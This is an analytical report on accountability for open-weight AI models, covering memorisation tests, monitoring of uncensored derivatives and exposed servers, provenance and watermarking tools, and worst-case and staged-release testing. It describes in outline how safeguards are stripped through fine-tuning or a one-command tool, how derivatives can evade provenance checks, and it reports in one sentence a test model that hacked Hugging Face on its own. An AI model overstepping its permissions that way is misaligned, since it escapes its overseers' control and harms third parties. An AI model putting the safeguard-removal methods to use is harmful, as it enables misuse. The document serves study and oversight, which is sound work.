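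That probability is the product of the probabilities of 50 individual tokens, so if each correct token had a 90% chance, the whole sequence would have a chance of only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised at 0.1% or more, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, and it reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words.

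A tester who has the weights needs only a single pass through the model to calculate the probability that it will output a given passage. With access only to a hosted model's answers, the tester would need about a thousand requests, on average, to see a passage with a 0.1% probability appear once. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 passages, so an equivalent test of that one short novel would take about 27 million requests.

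Showing that a model has memorised a text can be easier than measuring how much of it the model has memorised. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers recovered four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model. Researchers needed the weights to measure how much of each book each model had memorised, which was often very little. Such measurements can help a defendant as well as an author.

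Publication also makes it harder to enforce an order to destroy a model. Courts have ordered the destruction of pirated DVDs, and a US court could in principle order the same for a model it considered an infringing copy. If a court did this to Llama 3.1 70B, Meta could delete its own files, but most of the other copies would stay in use.

### A copy that stays the same

A developer cannot secretly change model weights that someone else has downloaded. Researchers can therefore repeat last year's test on the same model, and a court can examine the version that was in use at the time. Users of a hosted model have no assurance that it hasn't changed. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the April update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be subtle.

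Published weights can also be used to check commercial services that offer the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled answers from 31 services offering Llama models and compared them statistically with answers from the weights Meta had released, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. The answers differed for 11 services. Some of these may have compressed the model to save money, which is not necessarily dishonest, but customers might well want to know.

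A fixed copy of the published weights protects people who hold it or test against it, but a customer who relies on an inference provider may still be served something different. When a model is available only as a hosted service, outsiders have no independent standard to test it against. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from those of the official service, but the study had to use the official service itself as the standard.

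### Whether many eyes find faults

Serious flaws in open-source software can go unnoticed for years, even though anyone can inspect the code. This is a weaker claim than the programmer Eric Raymond's "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which defenders of open-source software often quote. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory, was in the public code of the encryption library OpenSSL for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool widely used in Java programs, went unnoticed from 2013 to 2021.

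In 2024 the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, and discovered that a trusted maintainer had planted a back door in the compression tool xz. The discovery depended heavily on luck, but also on the code being open, which let Freund investigate without anyone's permission.

Weights are harder to inspect than code. A programmer can find and correct the faulty lines in OpenSSL, but people who examine a model mostly have to test its behaviour, and they may miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. Flaws in a released model are also harder to repair. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns against expecting the benefits of open-source software to carry over neatly to advanced AI, and notes that people can go on using a flawed model after release. People can keep using old software too, but a company with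 a vulnerable server normally wants the fix, unlike someone who chose a model for its dangerous flaw.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that wider access makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. That seems about right, because publication lets people look for flaws, but someone still has to provide the time and expertise.

### Whether hosted models are any more accountable

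A critic can reply that hosted models are not accountable either, because only the company sees the logs and knows how it made its decisions. In the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI decided what to disclose. It said, fairly candidly, that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off and that the company launched the update anyway because trial users liked it.

Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with finding the fault, while OpenAI credits its own monitoring and its users' feedback. Outsiders cannot check the logs to determine which account is right. Withdrawing the update protected users, but it also ended outside researchers' access to the faulty version.

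Keeping weights private does not guarantee control, either. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own.

The critic is right that a company's oversight of its users does not make the company itself accountable. But a court may be able to compel the company to produce its private logs. A court cannot obtain logs from someone running a private copy of the model if nobody recorded what happened on it.

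Publishing a model's weights still leaves much of the developer's conduct hidden. Outsiders can test gpt-oss-120b as often as they like without learning exactly what OpenAI filtered from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned such filtering, but none gave precise details. A company that keeps a model's weights private can let auditors examine them, but it usually chooses the auditors.

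### Which parts of accountability change

Publication weakens the accountability of users, who are harder to identify, question and cut off unless they go through an inference provider.

Publishing a model's weights has mixed effects on oversight of its developer. Outsiders can check claims about the model's behaviour against the model itself, and can keep doing so for years, but the developer still does not have to answer them. Faults also become harder to correct, because even a developer that accepts a criticism and fixes the fault cannot make anyone use the new version.

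## Monitoring models after their weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use them, but outsiders can still see some of that use. People who modify the model upload their versions to hosting platforms, careless owners leave servers open to the internet, inference providers receive their customers' requests, and newspapers report harms. Monitoring means continually collecting these observations.

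In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any measurement of an AI system after deployment. They deliberately exclude how models spread from their survey, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4. This is a large omission for open-weight models, because an accountability forum needs to know where the copies are and how people have changed them before it can ask about anyone's conduct.

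An audit has stated criteria and ends in a finding. Counting the altered models on a platform every month is monitoring, but it becomes part of an audit when someone independent checks whether the platform removed the models its rules forbid and reports the result. The distinction isn't settled, and people at NIST's workshops asked what it was. Monitoring also doesn't have to involve surveillance of users. Anyone can count public files without reading conversations, whereas an inference provider looking for fraud has to examine what its customers write, usually with software.

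### Repositories and their declared parents

Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent, but this is optional and nobody verifies it. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on the platform in March 2026 and found usable parentage information for only 25.8%.

Popular models were better labelled, but even in the top fifth by downloads, 54.3% had no information about a parent model. For models below the 40th percentile, the figure was over 88%. Few of these unlabelled models are originals, since Lan and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of all models are derivatives. Lambert and Brand's shares for Qwen and Llama therefore cover only the minority of repositories that are labelled, and those labels are often wrong because people copy them from other repositories.

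### Counting uncensored models

People who remove a model's safeguards often advertise it, which makes their models easier to find than ordinary unlabelled derivatives. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) used this to survey Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted into types.

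| Type | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

The headline figure of 2.4 repackagings per model is the number of compressed copies divided by the number of originals. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original hardly reduces the model's availability, because copies survive under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

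That is plausible, but the copies are unevenly distributed. One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, and other people repackaged those about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average. The remaining originals average fewer than two copies, and many may have none. The researchers also didn't follow a sample of models to see what remained after a takedown. They mention that one repackager, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after the data was collected. They say that copies of its 936 files persist elsewhere, but not how many.

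A platform could probably have the most effect by acting on the accounts that repackage the most uncensored models. In the same data, at least 1,055 accounts produced uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three describes itself as part of another's team. Closing these accounts would also remove much harmless material, since one of them has uploaded more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary.

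Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how the model works inside. Then a free program called Heretic reduced the job to one command. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. A monitor who stopped counting in October 2025 would have badly underestimated the rate a few months later.

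10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. GPT-5 classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest were ambiguous. Searching GitHub is useful because an application's description tends to reveal more about its purpose than a model's does, but it doesn't show how often people use the applications.

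No human checked a sample of the classifications, and the researchers did not measure how many uncensored models they missed. The search could not find altered models whose uploaders did not disclose the change. It also left out ModelScope and private repositories. Two earlier studies that 10a Labs cites counted 8,608 and 11,000 uncensored models. Those counts are closer to 10a Labs' total for originals and copies together, so the difference may come mostly from definitions. The figure of 3,471 is best read as the number of openly advertised originals on one platform.

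### Servers that answer strangers

A second kind of monitoring is searching for models that are running. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it is on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for servers exposed this way over 293 days.

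The researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries, though far fewer servers were running at any one time. They saw 36% of the servers only once. The 13% they saw more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, produced nearly 76% of all observations. If they identified servers by internet address, a home computer whose address changes could also have been counted as several servers.

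Nearly half of the servers advertised the ability to call tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. At least 201 servers, or about one in 870, used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The total could be higher, because the researchers could read such instructions on only some of the servers.

Carrier Management (2026), which carried a Reuters report on the scan, gives a broader measure. The researchers could see the standing instructions of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is just under 2% of all the models observed. The 7.5% rate cannot be assumed to hold for the rest, since people who hide their instructions may differ from people who leave them visible. Finding instructions that could enable harm also does not show that anyone did harm.

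Misuse of an open server is also poor evidence against its owner, because anyone who finds the server can use it for free. A fraudster could write scam letters on a stranger's computer. SentinelLABS often could not tell what kind of network a server was on, and 16% or 19% of its network labels were blank, depending on the classification method. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server after a complaint, but nobody has similar power over a machine in somebody's home.

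The scan did show how uniform these servers are. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure the researchers tried, and 72% of the compressed formats they saw used four bits per parameter. A flaw in one popular version could therefore affect thousands of machines. The developer could publish a warning, but it has no list of affected operators to contact.

### Inference providers and private copies

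Inference providers can see their customers' requests but share little of what they learn. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors use and shares what it finds. Logs may contain personal data that the law forbids a company to pass on, and contracts with business customers often promise privacy. A provider could publish totals instead, such as the number of accounts it closed for fraud, but a court couldn't use a total to find the person who wrote a particular letter.

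Tse and colleagues suggest that developers who also host their models can watch for abuse on the hosted service and infer from it what people do with downloaded copies. If criminals start using a hosted chatbot to imitate pension offices, some people are probably doing the same with open weights. Monitoring the hosted service can reveal a new type of fraud, but it is a poor guide to how common the fraud is, because the people most worried about detection have the best reason to avoid that service.

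Private use is the largest gap in monitoring. A model running on someone's own laptop with Ollama's default setting sends no data to a developer and does not respond to scans. The 175,108 servers are those whose owners changed that setting, and nobody knows how many people kept the default. Most of those people are presumably doing nothing wrong, and many chose a private copy so that nobody could read their work. Closing the gap would require software on people's own computers that reports what they do. That would be surveillance on a very large scale, and anyone who objected could disable or remove the software because they control the machine.

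### Incident databases

Harm may come to light even when use does not. Several organisations collect reports of it, including the OECD, whose AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news stories, and the AI Incident Database. Such collections can show that a type of harm exists and sometimes which product was involved. Rao and colleagues list their main weaknesses:

- Each database has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, so totals are hard to compare.
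- Coverage depends heavily on what journalists find newsworthy.
- Companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and no central body receives reports.
- A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never appear as an incident at all.

The server scan became an entry in the OECD's monitor. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open-source models for scams and other crimes, and classifies this as an incident because harm has occurred. AI software generated both the summary and the classification, and the page carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views. A SentinelOne executive told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the published scan measured exposed servers and their settings and documented no victims. A count of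 incidents involving open-weight models would include this one alongside cases in which an identifiable person lost money.

Open weights also make it harder to trace an incident to a model. A victim of the pension fraud cannot tell from the letter which model wrote it, or even whether a model wrote it. Unless the police seize the fraudster's records, the case will probably be counted as ordinary fraud. Legal duties to report incidents could improve the databases, but organisations can report only the incidents they know about.

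### Inferring a model's parent from its weights

If an uploader leaves the parent field blank, or fills it in falsely, the weights themselves may supply the answer. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative resembles its parent far more closely than it resembles a model that somebody trained from scratch. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a free tool that uses this fact:

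1. It matches the corresponding parts of the two models, even where their makers have named them differently.
2. It reads the same positions in each, about half a million numbers from every large block of weights it samples. This takes roughly two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes for a model whose full files run to 15 gigabytes.
3. It calculates how similar the two sets of numbers are. One of its measures is the cosine, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.
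4. It compares the result with the similarity of models known to be unrelated.
5. It reports a match only at an estimated probability of 90% or more, and calls anything between 50% and 90% inconclusive.

A copy of Mistral 7B compressed to four bits per weight had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

The comparison with unrelated models matters because some measures give even unrelated models high similarity scores. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on one feature. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. Bin Adil and Aamir concluded from this case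 that a false accusation is the worst mistake such a tool can make, so their tool misses some derivatives to avoid false accusations.

Merged models have several parents, which Casper and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for identifying a model's origins. Bin Adil and Aamir have made progress with a tool that estimates how much each parent contributed. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents, so the tool finds the proportions, adding up to one, that best reproduce the merged model from a list of candidates. For a model whose maker had published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The results are misleading if the true parents are missing from the list.

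Similarity alone can't show which of two related models came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) solve this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two developers train the same parent model for different purposes, and the resulting children lie at equal distances from the parent on a map, one due east and the other due north. From the parent, the directions to the children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the eastern child, the parent lies due west and the other child north-west, so the directions are only 45 degrees apart and their cosine is about 0.71. The parent is therefore probably the model with the wider angle between the directions to the other two.

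In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, the method correctly identified which model was the parent and which the child in 95.3% of cases when given one additional related model. These results were checked against what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, and some of those declarations may be wrong. The method would fail if both children had changed in much the same way.

Sometimes a forum can send requests to a model but can't get its weights, as with the small company that sells access in the pension case. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another by checking whether their outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives.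 The largest of those models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that most worry governments.

An adapter can hide a model's origin in several ways. Reordering the model's internal units leaves its answers unchanged but moves its weights, so a direct comparison fails. Bin Adil and Aamir include a measure that ignores the order, though they don't claim it would stop a determined opponent. Adding layers can also work. Their tool found no match for SOLAR 10.7B, whose makers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. The most thorough method is distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. The two models then share no weights, so comparing weights can't connect them, although comparing outputs might.

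### Marks that a developer adds

A developer can also mark a model before publishing it. There are several ways of doing so, and they prove different things.

To fingerprint a model, the developer trains it to give an odd, secret answer to an odd, secret question. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is almost certainly a derivative. Someone who adapts the model can remove this response through further training or by merging the model with others, and a company that sells access to the model can block the answer if it learns the question. Some writers also use "fingerprint" for the natural resemblance that weight comparisons detect.

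A developer can watermark a model by adding a faint pattern to its weights, then later check a suspect file for that pattern. The pattern has to be weak enough not to harm the model and strong enough to survive changes to the weights. Distillation removes it, and a combination of several kinds of tampering can too.

*Watermarks in outputs.* The program that runs the model slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule, and anyone who knows the rule can detect the preference in a long enough text. Such a watermark could connect the fraudster's letters to a model, which the other marks can't do. But anyone running a downloaded copy can use a program without the rule. Developers can instead train the preference into the weights, although Casper and colleagues cite tests in which compression, further training, merging or pruning could make such watermarks undetectable.

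To sign a model file, the developer calculates a short code from it and applies a private cryptographic key to that code. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file came from the developer and has not been changed. A hospital, for example, can check that it has the genuine model. Signatures don't help trace modified versions, because any change to the file makes the signature invalid, and whoever changed it can leave the new file unsigned or sign it under a pseudonym.

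The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes making marks more resistant to modification as an open problem. The UK AI Security Institute is less concerned. It compares the methods to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which are useful even though a careful criminal wears gloves, and thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting platforms to adopt the methods. Developers have also been slow to adopt them. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance in the technical reports for 16 prominent open-weight models.

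### A good test on two million repositories

Even an accurate test can produce many false accusations if its target is rare. Suppose a platform has two million repositories, 3,471 of which contain original uncensored models, and a test detects 90% of those while raising a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others.

The test finds 0.9 × 3,471, or about 3,100, of the uncensored models and misses about 350. It also wrongly flags 0.001 × 1,996,529, or about 2,000, of the rest. So roughly 39% of the flagged repositories are innocent, although the test is right about 99.9% of innocent ones. Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal:

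| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 800 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 61% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 14% |
| 2.8% | 56,000 | 5% |

Published results for tests of parentage give some idea of which row is realistic. Li and colleagues ran the output test of Nikolić and colleagues on 160 true pairs and 2,400 false ones. It found 91.25% of the true pairs, and 99.32% of its matches were correct, which works out to 146 hits and one false alarm. The false alarm rate was about 0.04%, though one error is too few to estimate it precisely. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs, but this is weaker evidence, because a test that raises false alarms on 2.8% of unrelated pairs would have about a one in twenty chance of doing as well. They say the result means only "no errors at this scale".

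These tests also can't show whether somebody has removed a model's safeguards. They can show that a file derives from Llama, but thousands of harmless files do too. To check the safeguards, a platform would have to run the model and see what it refuses, which takes much more computation than reading a sample of its weights.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a statistical method for limiting false attributions to a level chosen in advance. This would help a platform plan, but the platform would still have to choose a very low level. The sensible use of any such test is to select repositories for human review. At ten minutes each, one person could review the roughly 5,100 flagged repositories in about five months. Deleting them automatically would wrongly punish about 2,000 uploaders.

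Tracing the origins of every model on a platform takes less computing than it seems to. Casper and colleagues consider it impractical to compare every model with every other, which takes millions of comparisons, but Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares each new model with only 37 well-known base models. At two minutes per model, a hundred ordinary computers could cover 2.75 million repositories in about 38 days. This would show which base model each derivative came from, but not the adapters in between.

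### The American plan to monitor first

The US government once had a plan for using this sort of information to make decisions. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a review of whether the government should restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, evaluate it against thresholds and be ready to act if a model crossed one.

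An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. If someone with a master's degree could make one with unregulated supplies from a specialist shop, the government would consider restricting either the models or the supplies. If the supplies were already heavily regulated, it would do nothing.

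President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but parts of the programme exist. NTIA wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match the best hosted ones, and CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do this. NIST AI 800-4, which covers monitoring methods, catalogues difficulties that Rao and colleagues drew from three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. It imposes no requirements. It presents open-weight models mainly as one barrier among many, and quotes a participant's remark that they are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". When CAISI published it, the agency invited comments on basic questions, including how often to monitor. Neither CAISI's assessments nor NIST AI 800-4 sets the thresholds that were supposed to determine which measurements should lead to action.

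Monitoring before acting has an obvious weakness when a release is irreversible. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a dangerous capability might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with it. If the model's weights are already public, the evidence comes too late to keep them private, though it is still useful for warning defenders and deciding what to do about the next model. Officials can get a few months' warning from hosted models, but this helps only if they have already decided what would make them act.

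### What a forum can do with the results

In the pension case, comparing weights could show that the derivative came from the developer's model, even if the person who adapted it had left the parent field blank. The platform's records would show when the derivative was uploaded, and a search might find repackaged copies. A forum could then ask the platform why it hosted the file and the developer what it knew about such alterations.

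Monitoring would not identify the person who adapted the model, who is known only by a pseudonym, or the customer, whose requests went to a company that kept no logs. 10a Labs did not try to identify the people behind the accounts it studied. To identify someone behind a pseudonym, investigators need records held by a platform, payment company or internet provider, and usually the legal power to demand them. Monitors also cannot impose sanctions. 10a Labs can publish a list of the busiest repackagers, but only Hugging Face can close their accounts.

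One strength of weight comparisons as evidence is that anyone with both files can repeat the calculation. A developer accused over an adapted model can hire an expert to check the result, and a court does not have to trust whoever ran it first. The platform needs to keep a copy of any file it takes down, or there may be nothing left to compare.

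## Testing and independent audit

To determine whether a developer took reasonable care before publishing a model, someone has to compare the model, or the developer's conduct, with a standard and report the result. Monitoring cannot show this, though it can show that somebody has altered a published model and roughly where it runs.

### The parts of an audit

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared American audit systems for things as different as children's toys, company accounts and nursing homes. They treat an audit as a comparison between how a product performs and what somebody has clearly said it should do. The features they compare fall into roughly five groups: criteria, access to evidence, independence, a report, and follow-up.

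| Part | Developer's own testing | Informal outside research | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The developer chooses them | The researcher chooses them | Someone other than the developer fixes them in advance |
| Access | Everything the developer has | Whatever is public, including open weights | The model and the developer's internal records |
| Independence | None | Usually complete | The developer neither chooses nor pays the auditor |
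| Report | The developer decides what to publish | The researcher decides | The auditor must report to a forum |
| Follow-up | The developer decides | Publicity at most | Someone can demand a correction or impose a penalty |

The last column describes an ideal that many real audits fall short of. Raji and colleagues warn that a nominally independent audit may be no better than self-examination if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees and faces no consequences for a bad result.

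Vague criteria also make an audit useless. A developer can clearly fail a requirement that its model refuse 95% of the requests on a fixed list, but not a requirement that the model be "safe". Auditors can also miss a fault by not testing for it. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers raised the issue, it emerged that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

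Publishing weights gives auditors only part of the access they need, because they still need the developer's cooperation to see the training data, the unpublished test results or the minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

### Worst-case testing

A worst-case test of an open-weight model measures what the model can do after a capable attacker has modified it. Developers used to judge open-weight releases mainly by how often the model refused harmful requests, which is the wrong measure because an adapter can remove the refusals.

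The best-documented example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published alongside the model. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They then played the attacker:

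1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general abilities survived.
2. They trained it to research biology questions with a web browser. The training material included laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. They trained a separate version on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

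They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin, and human experts were better at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, collaborated on four further tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with a browser.

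The hacking results were weaker. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the modified model's failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, and extra training on hacking did little to fix these problems. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

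The study has two main weaknesses. OpenAI attacked its own model but not its competitors', so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what was already available. OpenAI also used small training sets and basic tools, so a better attacker might get more out of the model than it did. The conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk is therefore more reliable than any estimate of its maximum ability.

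As an audit, the study is strong on access and reporting but weak on independence. SecureBio helped with tests, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback, but OpenAI set the criteria and made the release decision, which nobody outside the company could have stopped. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that OpenAI measured itself against a standard that kept changing, under its own internal rules and with no external oversight. The paper adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

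The result of a worst-case test also depends on the attacker the developer has in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers state the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Otherwise, two developers can both report a pass even though one assumed the attacker was a student and the other assumed a government laboratory. Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

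### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge open releases by marginal risk. This is sensible for a single decision. If three published models can already explain how to do something dangerous, withholding a fourth that explains it equally well does not make anyone safer.

A marginal test can fail because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a model that scores 80 on some benchmark could seriously help a novice build a weapon, and the best published model scores 50. If each developer allows itself four points more than the existing best, the first can publish a model scoring 54 and the next can publish one scoring 58. The eighth release would reach 82, which is above the danger threshold, even though every release passed the marginal test.

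Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A fixed ceiling would stop the sequence at 80, whatever other developers had published. Judging releases by marginal risk also creates an awkward incentive, because one careless release makes every other developer's next release look safer.

The baseline can move quickly. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests models' ability to build attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% the following month. A new model scoring 30% would have been a large advance in June but not by August.

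### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 tries to combine worst-case testing, marginal risk and absolute limits. In it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things together: in what settings people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. The result places the model in one of three zones.

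| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously trained derivatives | Publish the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take precautions | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit set for a field such as biological or cyber risk | Suspend or postpone release |

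Of the zones, yellow differs most between open-weight and hosted models, because the developer cannot rely on identity checks and request filters once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models. They also admit that if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining protection is other people's defences.

The framework combines its four factors by "holistic judgment" and leaves the detailed red lines to a companion document, so two honest teams could easily put the same model in different zones. It also bases the level of testing on how a model compares with the best hosted ones. A model that exceeds them should have an outside audit, one that equals them should follow standard test procedures, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. The best open-weight models have generally trailed hosted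 ones by months, so the audit requirement would apply to very few of them, if any, which is a serious gap in a framework that otherwise accounts carefully for irreversibility.

Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI first let selected security organisations test the model, then opened wider access through its service, and released the weights last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.AI published the model's scores on two hacking tests and held the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation.

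Two weeks is enough time to find some faults and warn some defenders, but it is a short time to repair the software that a model can attack. The delay also did not keep a strong hacking capability private, since researchers at Anthropic and Epoch AI later built attacks with GLM-5.3. The framework's account of the release does not specify what finding would have made Z.AI withhold the weights. Without such a criterion, a staged release provides time to prepare but is not a test that the model could fail.

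### Stages with outside testers

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, set out a similar approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, about two weeks after publishing the weights of its model Inkling. The company proposes giving defenders early access through a hosted service, then letting approved defenders train the model further, giving safety researchers access to its internals, and allowing monitored public use. Publication of the weights may follow if the evidence supports it.

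The intermediate stage, in which customers train a model that stays on the company's computers, allows most of the customisation that people want from open weights, and the company can still see misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells this service as Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its overseers. Thinking Machines also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, and concluded that neither the original nor the altered versions added material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

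Outside involvement was broader than OpenAI had described for gpt-oss, but the proposal summarises the findings without scores, so readers can't judge how close the comparisons were. The company also admits that it has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should stop a release. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the accompanying model card much shorter than those he was used to from American laboratories.

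### How much testing to require

OpenAI could afford a worst-case test that would bankrupt a small developer. One answer is to make the testing effort proportional to the risk. Tse and colleagues draw on a June 2026 paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, to argue that developers need evaluations designed for open weights and should not simply borrow those made for hosted models.

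*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out what proportionality would mean for AI tests in general, using three conditions from European Union law. A test must give the regulator useful information about the risk, there must be no less burdensome test that is equally informative, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

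A developer can test in stages whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, starting with HonestCyberEval, which is cheap because it shows the model which lines of code to examine. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so the developer can stop testing. Success is much weaker evidence of what the model can do in real conditions, so the developer then moves on to BountyBench, which is more realistic, and perhaps to CyberGym, which covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most.

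Running the simpler tests first makes good sense for open weights, because weak models then don't need the more demanding ones. But the first tests must rarely understate what a model can do. A model might fail them because the tester used poor tools, and if its weights are then released, the mistake can't be reversed. Mougan and colleagues count open availability as an early sign of higher risk, which would justify testing an open-weight model for longer before concluding that it is harmless. They do not claim to know how to measure when the burden of testing becomes excessive.

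### Government tests of published models

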